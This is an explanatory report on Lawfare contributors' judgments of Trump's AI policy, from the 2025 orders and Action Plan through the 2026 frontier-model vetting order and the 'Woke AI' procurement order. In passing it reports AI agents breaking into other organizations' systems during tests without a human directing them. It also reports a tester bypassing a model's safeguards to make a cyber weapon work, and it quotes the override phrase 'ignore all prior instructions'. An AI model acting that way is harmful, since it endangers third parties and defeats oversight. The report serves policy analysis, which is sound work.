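# Lawfare on Trump's AI policy: the January 2025 order, the AI Action Plan and the judgments of its contributors

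## Lawfare, the January 2025 order and the July 2025 plan

President Donald Trump set out his second-term artificial intelligence (AI) policy in two main steps. On 23 January 2025 he signed an executive order on AI. An executive order binds federal agencies but is not a statute, and a later president can revoke it. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which contains about 90 recommendations. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, followed the policy from the first week, and its writers and podcast guests reached rather different judgments about it.

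### Lawfare and its contributors

Lawfare is a non-profit publication that describes itself as non-partisan and covers subjects such as national security law, cybersecurity and executive power. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its contributors include its own editors, academics, practicing lawyers, journalists, and current and former officials. They sign their pieces, so a judgment that appears in Lawfare belongs to its author. In July 2025 Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law started *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025), who host it, announced it in *Lawfare Presents*. They interview people who develop, regulate or use AI, and record quick reactions when policy news breaks.

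Kevin Frazier, a senior editor at Lawfare, held a fellowship in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas. Alan Rozenshtein was an associate professor of law at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda and manipulation, was at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy and was a contributing editor at Lawfare.

Four guests discussed the Action Plan with Frazier in the *Scaling Laws* episode of 24 July 2025, cited here as Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025). Janet Egan was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, and Jessica Brandt held a similar post at the Council on Foreign Relations. Neil Chilson, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Tim Fist directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress,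 a think tank that works on science and infrastructure. They recorded the episode within hours of the plan's release, probably while Trump was still speaking at the launch, and had not yet worked through the orders he signed with it.

The wiki article *AI Action Plan* identifies Dean Ball, who then advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on AI, as the plan's primary staff drafter. On the day of the release, Ball published a post titled *America's AI Action Plan* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in which he wrote of the questions "we set about to answer". His interview on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* came out three weeks later, on 14 August.

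Two of these affiliations have since changed. The Lawfare page for a later *Scaling Laws* episode by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus lists Rozenshtein as on leave from Minnesota and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2025 he still introduced himself by his Minnesota post. Frazier had become a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, Chilson's organization, by the time of a *Scaling Laws* episode with Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026).

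### The Biden AI order

Trump's first act on AI was to revoke the Biden AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed on 30 October 2023. The order was very long. It set out eight guiding principles, including safety, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy, and assigned dozens of tasks to agencies. NIST, the federal standards institute, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems.

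The order's most demanding part concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

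Under the order the Secretary of Commerce had to make the developers of such models report to the government on a continuing basis. They would have to disclose

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response.

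Until Commerce set technical criteria, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

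According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to establish the reporting duties in September 2024, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing it. Some Republicans in Congress objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong tool for collecting this information.

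### The revocation and Frazier's note

Trump revoked the Biden AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The order lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, with the AI order as item 59. Its opening section discusses diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation. It mentions AI only in the title of the revoked order, so it gives no specific reason for revoking that order.

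*Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) appeared in Lawfare the next morning. The losses it describes are all measures against risk: the reporting requirements for large labs such as Google and OpenAI, the US AI Safety Institute's intended role in checking that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society, and the steps agencies were to take to protect the public when they adopted AI. Frazier expected the new administration to put less weight on safeguards and more on AI development. He thought any new order would probably leave out protections on privacy, misinformation and bias, in line with the Republican platform's call to speed up AI research and deployment.

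Frazier also noted that Trump left in place a second Biden AI order, signed six days before Biden left office and meant to speed the construction of AI data centers on federal land. He suggested that Trump's wish to see the AI sector grow "may explain" this. That guess fits the order's content, since it was the part of Biden's AI policy that helped companies build.

The note's account of what was lost needs some qualification. According to the line under its headline, Trump reversed the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models" (the most capable models of the day). Yet the AI Safety Institute did not depend on the Biden AI order. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department had set it up under older powers, and its staff could carry on until told otherwise. (The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June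 2025.) The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* goes further, arguing that agencies had essentially finished the tasks in the Biden AI order, so its repeal changed little by itself. The repeal did remove the mandate behind the unfinished reporting rule. It also removed the order that had called for the memos, guidelines and programs agencies had already produced, and somebody had to decide which of those to keep.

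Some ideas in the Biden AI order returned after it was revoked. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that certain tasks in Executive Order 14409, from 2026, resemble tasks in the Biden order, though the newer order relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

### The January order

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Trump signed on 23 January, dealt with what to keep. An earlier order, of 20 January, had already revoked the Biden AI order, though many summaries credit the 23 January order with doing so. The confusion is understandable, because the later order's first section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But no later section revokes anything by name, and section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive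 Order 14110". In a letter to Congress of 17 March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump also attributes the revocation to the order of 20 January.

The January order is just over a page long. Section 2 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing, and three tasks follow from that policy.

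The order directed the president's science advisor, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security advisor to review everything agencies had done under the Biden AI order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the three found was or might be inconsistent with the dominance policy, as far as the law allowed. The same officials had 180 days to send the president an action plan. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for the rest of the executive branch, had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. OMB issued replacements that April.

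The Council on Foreign Relations' summary combines the first two tasks into a "180-day review". The order sets the 180-day deadline for the plan. The review was to begin immediately and has no end date.

Frazier's forecast of two days earlier was right on the main point, as the order contains no safeguards on privacy or misinformation. It does mention bias, but its aim of AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" is a complaint about the political slant of AI systems, whereas the Biden AI order addressed systems that discriminate against people in hiring, housing or health care.

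### The Action Plan

The Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, 181 days after the January order. Its listed authors are Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security advisor. On the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website its 30 sections fall under three "pillars":

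- **Accelerate AI innovation** (15 sections). This covers deregulation, open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), worker training, scientific data, research into how AI systems work, and the use of AI in government and the military. Chilson thought it the least well-defined of the three.
- **Build American AI infrastructure** (8 sections). Here are permits for data centers and power plants, the electric grid, chip factories, the electricians and other trades needed to build it all, and cybersecurity.
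- **Lead in international AI diplomacy and security** (7 sections). The White House wants to sell American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in standards bodies and tighten export controls on chips. Government testing of frontier models for national security risks and a section on biosecurity are also here.

The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments by its researchers, sets out three principles meant to run through the whole plan. American workers should gain from AI. AI systems should be free from ideological bias and pursue objective truth. The government should prevent the misuse or theft of advanced technology and watch for new and unforeseen risks. Lawfare's notice on the day of the plan's release, Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), reduced the third principle to preventing theft, leaving out the part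 about danger from AI itself.

The July panel was not sure how much the first principle meant. Frazier pointed out that in his statement at the front of the document, Trump discusses global competition and technological dominance but never mentions workers. Chilson said the promise that workers and their families will "gain from the opportunities" of the technology could refer to gains as citizens or consumers and guarantee nothing about their jobs. He did find the attention to plumbers and electricians new, since most talk of retraining concerns people who have lost their jobs to AI.

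#### Legal status

The plan's stated objective is "to articulate policy recommendations". It is neither a law nor an executive order, and it does not require companies to do anything. Its items appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", usually with the name of an agency that should take the lead. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, writes in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the key proposals are only proposals and are restricted to tools the federal government already has.

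Commentary can make the plan sound more binding than it is. The policy database AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the document as "enacted", as if it were a statute. Frazier (2025), in the longer article *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, describes the plan as directing agencies to act, and CSET sometimes does too. On the July panel, Fist proposed a better test, which is whether a measure gives a particular agency a mandatory task with a deadline. If it doesn't, he thought it very unlikely to happen. Many parts of both the Biden AI order and the January order pass this test, but the Action Plan mostly does not. Its recommendations take effect only if someone turns them into an order, a rule, a contract term or a budget line.

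Trump did this at once for part of the plan, with three companion orders that he signed the same day:

- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* aims to speed up approval of data centers and the energy projects that supply them.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for selling packages of American hardware, models and software abroad.
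- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* uses procurement, meaning the government's own purchasing, to keep what the administration regards as ideological bias out of the language models that agencies buy.

#### Public comments and omissions

Before drafting the plan, OSTP and the National Science Foundation asked the public for suggestions, and more than 10,000 people and organizations responded. CSET found many of their recommendations in the final text and thought this might explain why early reactions were so favorable. The Lawfare panel's approval was informed, but it too came partly from people who found their own ideas in the plan. CNAS, where Egan worked, and Fist's Institute for Progress had both sent in recommendations, and Frazier told Fist on air that Fist's paper on special zones for AI computing had clearly been persuasive.

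They still noticed gaps. Fist observed that the word "immigration" does not appear in the plan. He did not think immigration would necessarily solve the shortage of construction workers, since Taiwan and South Korea have shortages too, but he was concerned about highly skilled people. His institute had found that more than half of the top AI startups it examined from the previous two years had at least one immigrant co-founder. Its proposals for making high-skilled immigration easier were not in the plan, which he attributed to politics. CSET gives the same explanation, noting that many respondents, including Google, had stressed immigration, but that the issue divides Trump's supporters.

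The other gap was copyright. AI companies train their models on text and images, much of it copyrighted, and whether they need permission depends largely on "fair use", the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. In March, OpenAI had asked the administration to support the industry's side. Courts had ruled both for and against AI companies. In an analysis for Georgetown Law, Matthew Sparks cites a February 2025 ruling against a company that had trained a non-generative system on a publisher's legal summaries, and a June ruling that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use.

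Egan thought the White House had avoided copyright because it was so contentious, but that it might eventually have to act because other countries put fewer limits on the data their developers can use. Chilson thought the executive branch could do little about copyright beyond steps like asking the Copyright Office for a report. Sparks suspected that Hollywood's lobbying had offset the AI industry's, though his evidence is mainly how much the entertainment industry spends on politics. Trump's speech launching the plan complicates that theory because, as Frazier reported, he spoke in favor of training AI on copyrighted material. Trump evidently had a view, and Chilson's explanation best accounts for its absence from the plan, since fair use is for courts to apply and Congress to change, and the plan had no agency to assign the job to.

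## AI dominance and the place of safety

The January order made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy without explaining what would count as dominance. The White House wrote of sustaining and enhancing it, which assumes America already had it, while the Action Plan's introduction, as CNAS reprints it, describes a race to achieve it. The introduction comes closest to defining dominance when it says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Trump's statement at the front of the plan goes further, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On any of these readings, dominance means ranking first, above all ahead of China. A country could do that whether or not its developers were careful, so the goal doesn't determine how much safety the government should demand.

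### What Trump dropped and what he kept

Whether the administration gave up on AI safety depends on what "safety" means. It can mean duties that developers owe before they release a model, like the reporting duties in the Biden AI order. It can also mean tests the government runs to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a network. Researchers often use it for the scientific work of explaining why AI systems behave as they do and making them reliable. Trump ended the duties on his first day in office and did not replace them in 2025. The Action Plan kept the tests and the research, and recommended more of both.

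CAISI, an office of NIST, does much of the testing. Its name lost the word "safety" in June 2025, but its work continued. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, a Lawfare article on government contracting, that the office agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to evaluate their models before and after release. Those agreements survived the change of administration and the renaming. In July 2025 Chilson took the plan's many references to CAISI as a sign that it was "clearly sticking around". By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, and CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

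The emphasis moved from risks to society in general to national security. In Frazier's summary of the plan, CAISI tests AI systems for national security risks, watches for hostile use of foreign systems, and recruits experts for this work. The main worry is that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a project on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its output) and on methods of controlling AI systems. It also recommends that several agencies run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and effectiveness. In the July panel, Frazier and colleagues mostly justified this work by its usefulness. Brandt said that people adopt a system more readily when they know how it will perform. Egan said that we still "don't really understand why AI systems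 go weird sometimes", and that until we do, the military and critical infrastructure can't rely on them. This reasoning makes reliability research part of the pursuit of dominance, but it doesn't support precautions that only slow a developer down.

The plan's biosecurity section comes at the end. Fist liked its approach of having companies that make custom genetic sequences check who their customers are, since AI tools make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. Egan regretted that the section doesn't mention China. The plan talks of working with allies, but Covid had shown that a threat can start anywhere, and she thought the United States could share some good practices with a competitor without giving away sensitive technology. Brandt called the section good at a high level but "not totally fleshed out". She also welcomed the recommendations on preparing the government to respond to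 AI incidents. She agreed with the aim of helping companies protect their models from hackers and insiders, but found almost nothing about how to achieve it.

### Pivot, balance or speed bumps

Chilson saw the plan as continuing the shift from the Biden administration's "overly cautious, risk fearing approach" to one that treats AI as an opportunity to seize. He expected the change to last because the rivalry with China "anchors it somewhat". He thought the idea that it would be enough for America to be careful on its own had lost much of its appeal.

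Egan thought the administration had balanced innovation against risk well. As evidence, she cited online praise for the plan that day from both people worried about safety and people who wanted faster progress. She and Chilson were partly looking at different things. He pointed to the removal of duties on developers, while she valued the tests and research included in the plan.

Frazier argued on 28 July that Washington had reached a new consensus, "innovation with speed bumps", under which development would continue with set points for evaluation and correction. Regulators would attach conditions to a model's deployment rather than forbid it. Halting AI development, he wrote, was "definitively off the table". He called China America's "AI muse" because the size of the speed bumps would depend on how fast Chinese developers progressed. Washington had yet to settle where to put them and who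 would decide. Frazier was uneasy about who would decide because the plan spreads such decisions over dozens of agencies with no clear coordination or democratic oversight.

Frazier bases his case for a consensus on the plan's warm reception. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "cautiously promising", and the Atlantic Council found it "deliberative and thorough". Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations saw it as part of a continuing bipartisan approach. Frazier also scrolled through X, Bluesky and LinkedIn in the hours after the release and found fairly uniform approval. He then spent several days at AI-themed happy hours on Capitol Hill and found that the risk provisions had pleasantly surprised people who worry about AI. He thought their surprise reasonable, given the language about dominance in the January order and a speech in which Vice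 President JD Vance had scolded the European Union for putting similar safeguards first.

This is decent evidence about the people who work on AI policy in Washington, but not about many others. Frazier acknowledged that most Americans ranked the subject well below health care and the economy, and that support for the plan might depend on their indifference. The praise also came with reservations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* commends the investment in interpretability but warns that the provisions on state laws and "objective" models could divide the parties. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the plan's cuts to red tape, but its *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* found "several high-stakes gaps" where the government might need to do more, including interpretability. That seems harsh, since the plan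 recommends interpretability research, though a recommendation without a deadline or a budget may well count as a gap.

### Open-weight models

China's influence on the plan is clearest in its support for open-weight models. Frazier recalled that, not long before, policymakers had regarded closed models as the only safe way to advance the technology. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable open model, and Congress began to fear that the whole world would build on it. The plan recommends giving academics more access to computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and has a Commerce Department agency promote the adoption of open models. Chilson, a strong supporter of open source, was pleased and said such a prominent place for it had not been "a foregone conclusion".

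Publishing a model's weights is risky because the developer cannot take them back, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and use the model out of the developer's sight. On the panel, Frazier mentioned the two traditional fears, that open models give China American technology and that they help people make biological weapons. Egan pointed out that even the plan's section on open source mentions the need to protect as well as to share. Still, the plan recommends guarding the weights of commercial models against theft while encouraging other developers to publish theirs. These recommendations are consistent only if the open models are not dangerous, which someone has to check.

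### Brandt's objection

Brandt welcomed the plan's attention to evaluations but noted that its section on testing did not mention mitigation, the steps that reduce a danger once a test has found it. The leading companies had signed safety frameworks promising that if an evaluation showed a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, they would hold it back until they had sufficient mitigations. She said there was nothing close to a consensus on what counts as sufficient or "who gets to decide". She guessed that in 18 to 24 months one of these companies' models would be able to cause real harm at scale, perhaps through biology or advanced cyberattacks. By then a company might have spent $20 billion or more on a single training run, and the government would have to weigh that investment against the danger. She also wanted officials to work out which information companies must give the government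 and which they may choose to share.

Her objection is a serious problem for Frazier's thesis, because the plan's tests would slow a release only if the developer, or an official with the power to intervene, acted on the result, whereas a speed bump slows every car.

### Mythos and the June order

This became a practical matter in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted its release, citing the model's hacking ability. The company let selected organizations use the model to secure their software. No federal rule required the restriction. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

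Within weeks the administration was reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's attitude to risk and why it lacked clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory. Frazier and Ball had proposed a voluntary period in which CAISI could "kick the tires" of a new model.

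Trump was due to sign an order along these lines on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, and concluded that voluntary cooperation was "the ceiling" of this administration's frontier AI policy, not the floor. They also warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and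 would probably overreach.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version that gave the government 30 days of access instead of the draft's 90. Chilson's anchor held only in part. Concern about China delayed the order and probably helped shorten the access period, but Trump signed it while China was still competing with the United States.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

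- They had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- They had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access.

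The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) places the 30 days before a model's release to the public, but the order places them before its release "to other trusted partners". The public release comes after that, and the order sets no limit on how long after. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

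The order answers part of Brandt's question, since it names an official who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It doesn't specify what a developer must then fix, or when the model is safe enough to release. Tillipman objected to the choice of official, since CAISI already had the access agreements and the experience, yet its parent agency is only consulted. The standard is also secret. She cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implement the order. She wants CAISI to publish a common method and leave only the classified details of threats to the NSA.

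*Just Security*, a law and policy site, thought the testing was worthwhile and that the order's main flaw was not making it mandatory. It argued that a voluntary scheme cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

### How voluntary the system is

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce was probably relying on export control law, which until then had applied to AI mainly through controls on chips.

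Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, thought the legal theory plausible but called the letter "standardless" and urged Congress to set out a proper process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with the government rather than challenge them in court. The startup Legion LegalTech did sue, and a Lawfare podcast considered whether judges would end up defining the power to switch a model off.

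This is close to the situation Brandt had described. An evaluator reported that a model was dangerous, the developer disagreed, and nobody had settled beforehand what would count as a sufficient fix. The episode also exceeded the "ceiling" that Frazier and Rozenshtein had described 17 days earlier, though it bore out their warning about improvisation.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing that no law authorizes. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the move against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use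 secret standards to punish companies he dislikes or demand changes to their models' output. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor he expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

"Licensing" slightly overstates the arrangement, since the June order creates no permit and the OpenAI delay began with a request. But that request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused one. In practice, the leading American developers again had to deal with the government before releasing a model, and the duties that Trump revoked in January 2025 had mostly been reporting requirements.

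According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the White House finished the framework by 3 August and presented it the next day to companies, and those present agreed to it. The White House declined to publish the text, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the framework covers only closed models and that officials told companies they would not test open-weight models for now. The government's review therefore leaves out the models that developers cannot withdraw once released.

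At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment more or less puts Frazier's speed bumps in place, but the public cannot see where these safeguards apply or how strict they are.

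### Brandt's forecast and a proposed ban

Brandt's 18 to 24 months run from January to July 2027. If anything, she expected dangerous capabilities too late, because Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only nine months after she spoke. Gao reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. These intrusions were real, and it is disturbing that the agents acted without a human attacker directing them, but the break-ins happened during tests and fell far short of harm at scale.

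Frazier, who claimed that a halt to AI development was off the table, has so far been right that Washington would not impose one, but members of Congress are now openly proposing it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than humans or show listed "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*'s November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. In May some of Trump's own supporters, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, asked the president for mandatory testing, though not for a pause.

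## The "Woke AI" order: truth-seeking, neutrality and free speech

The government's safety tests depended on developers agreeing to them. Over political bias it had a lever of its own, because it could refuse to buy a model. Trump used it in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, one of the three companion orders of July 2025. Under its terms, set out in the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) that developers built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

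- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

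The order covers only the models that the government buys. Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025) discussed it nine days after the signing in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, an episode of Lawfare's podcast. Rozenshtein thought the limit to government purchases was important because some people had feared that the government would refuse to buy from any company whose public models it disliked. Under the order, a company can sell "WokeGPT" to the public and a different model to the government.

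The order also told OMB to write guidance that allowed for technical limits, left vendors room for different approaches and made exceptions for national security systems. Vendors may meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications, evaluations or other documents. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

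Rozenshtein read the disclosure option as a way to satisfy the whole neutrality rule, which he thought made the rule much less strict. That reading is probably too broad. The option concerns transparency about a developer's judgments, but the sentence requiring models to be neutral tools has no exception for disclosure. A developer that published a slanted system prompt might meet the transparency requirement and still violate the neutrality requirement.

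### The preamble and the operative text

Rozenshtein said the order read as if two people had written it. The opening section attacks DEI as a destructive ideology and connects it with critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. The later sections are sober and technical, and they define "agency" and "LLM" but not "DEI" or "woke". He guessed, without inside information, that the drafter had satisfied Trump's political base in the preamble and then tried to isolate the preamble from the rest of the order. DiResta compared the later sections to "ignore all prior instructions", a phrase people type to make a chatbot abandon its system prompt.

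DEI also appears outside the order's preamble. The neutrality principle gives it as the only example of a dogma, and an official who wanted to know what it meant would have to go back to the preamble. OMB's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the principle almost word for word but refers only to "ideological dogmas", dropping the DEI example and with it the link to the preamble. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears in the guidance only in the title of Trump's order.

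### The First Amendment argument

The First Amendment protects private speech from government interference. Rozenshtein, who teaches constitutional law, thought the order was probably lawful and cited Supreme Court cases from memory to support this view.

Rozenshtein began with the government's right to choose what it buys for its own use. He reasoned that since the government may hold and express views, it may also prefer a tool that suits its purposes. His main authority was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on abortion counseling in federally funded family planning projects. Rozenshtein described the rule as denying money to providers that also offered abortions. The rule was narrower, because an organization could still offer abortions through a separate project with other money. This correction helps his case, since the Court relied on that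 freedom and an AI company that sells different models to different customers has it too.

Rozenshtein's next premise, that the government may not use its money to control what a contractor says elsewhere, was right, but he got the facts of his example wrong. He recalled a case from the early 2000s in which the government had made groups promote abstinence in return for money from PEPFAR, the American program against AIDS abroad. The case is evidently *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, decided in 2013, and the condition was that groups adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, not that they promote abstinence. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, because a group cannot hold a belief only while it is spending federal money. The government may define the program it pays for, but may not "leverage funding to regulate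 speech outside the contours of the program itself".

Another of his examples, apparently *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), helps him less. He said the government had refused to fund lawyers if they also argued against certain laws, and he treated this as separate speech too. But the restriction applied inside the cases the government was funding, where lawyers for welfare claimants could not challenge welfare law. The Court struck it down, five to four, because those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. The government therefore can't always control speech it pays for. Still, when an official uses a model to summarize a file or draft a letter, the model is doing the government's own work, so *Rust* looks like the closer case.

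The last premise, that the order touches only the product sold, is correct as a reading of its text. Rozenshtein reached the same conclusion in a Lawfare article that August. Its opening, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, calls the order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable "if imperfectly articulated". He attributed the order's odd structure to the compromises of making "rational policy under an irrational regime". On the podcast, he doubted that any big AI company would sue a customer with so much to spend. If he is right, the courts may never decide whether the order is constitutional.

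Senator Ed Markey disagreed, calling the order unconstitutional interference with private speech, and *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* reports that some experts thought he was right. Techdirt's *Trump’s Two-Faced AI Policy* argues that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding what constitutes truth. That is a good objection to a law about what private companies may publish, but a weaker one when the government is a buyer, because a buyer has to judge whether a product is accurate. Rozenshtein himself said that any attempt to dictate the content of models outside procurement would raise "huge First Amendment issues". DiResta described such an attempt by Missouri's attorney general, who had demanded documents from AI companies, apparently because a chatbot hadn't ranked Trump first among presidents on opposing antisemitism.

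#### Compelled disclosure

DiResta also asked about the disclosure terms, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Rozenshtein cited *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under the ruling, a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

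Rozenshtein remembered the core of the test but not its limit on how burdensome a disclosure can be. He thought a requirement to disclose a system prompt would pass easily because the prompt is just text that a buyer may reasonably ask to see. In his view, laws that made developers disclose safety risks would be harder to defend because such risks are more speculative. He noted that tobacco companies had defeated graphic warnings on their packets, as they did in a federal appeals court in 2012. But a different appeals court upheld a newer set in 2024, so the test may allow more than he suggested.

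### Whether the terms will shape everyone's models

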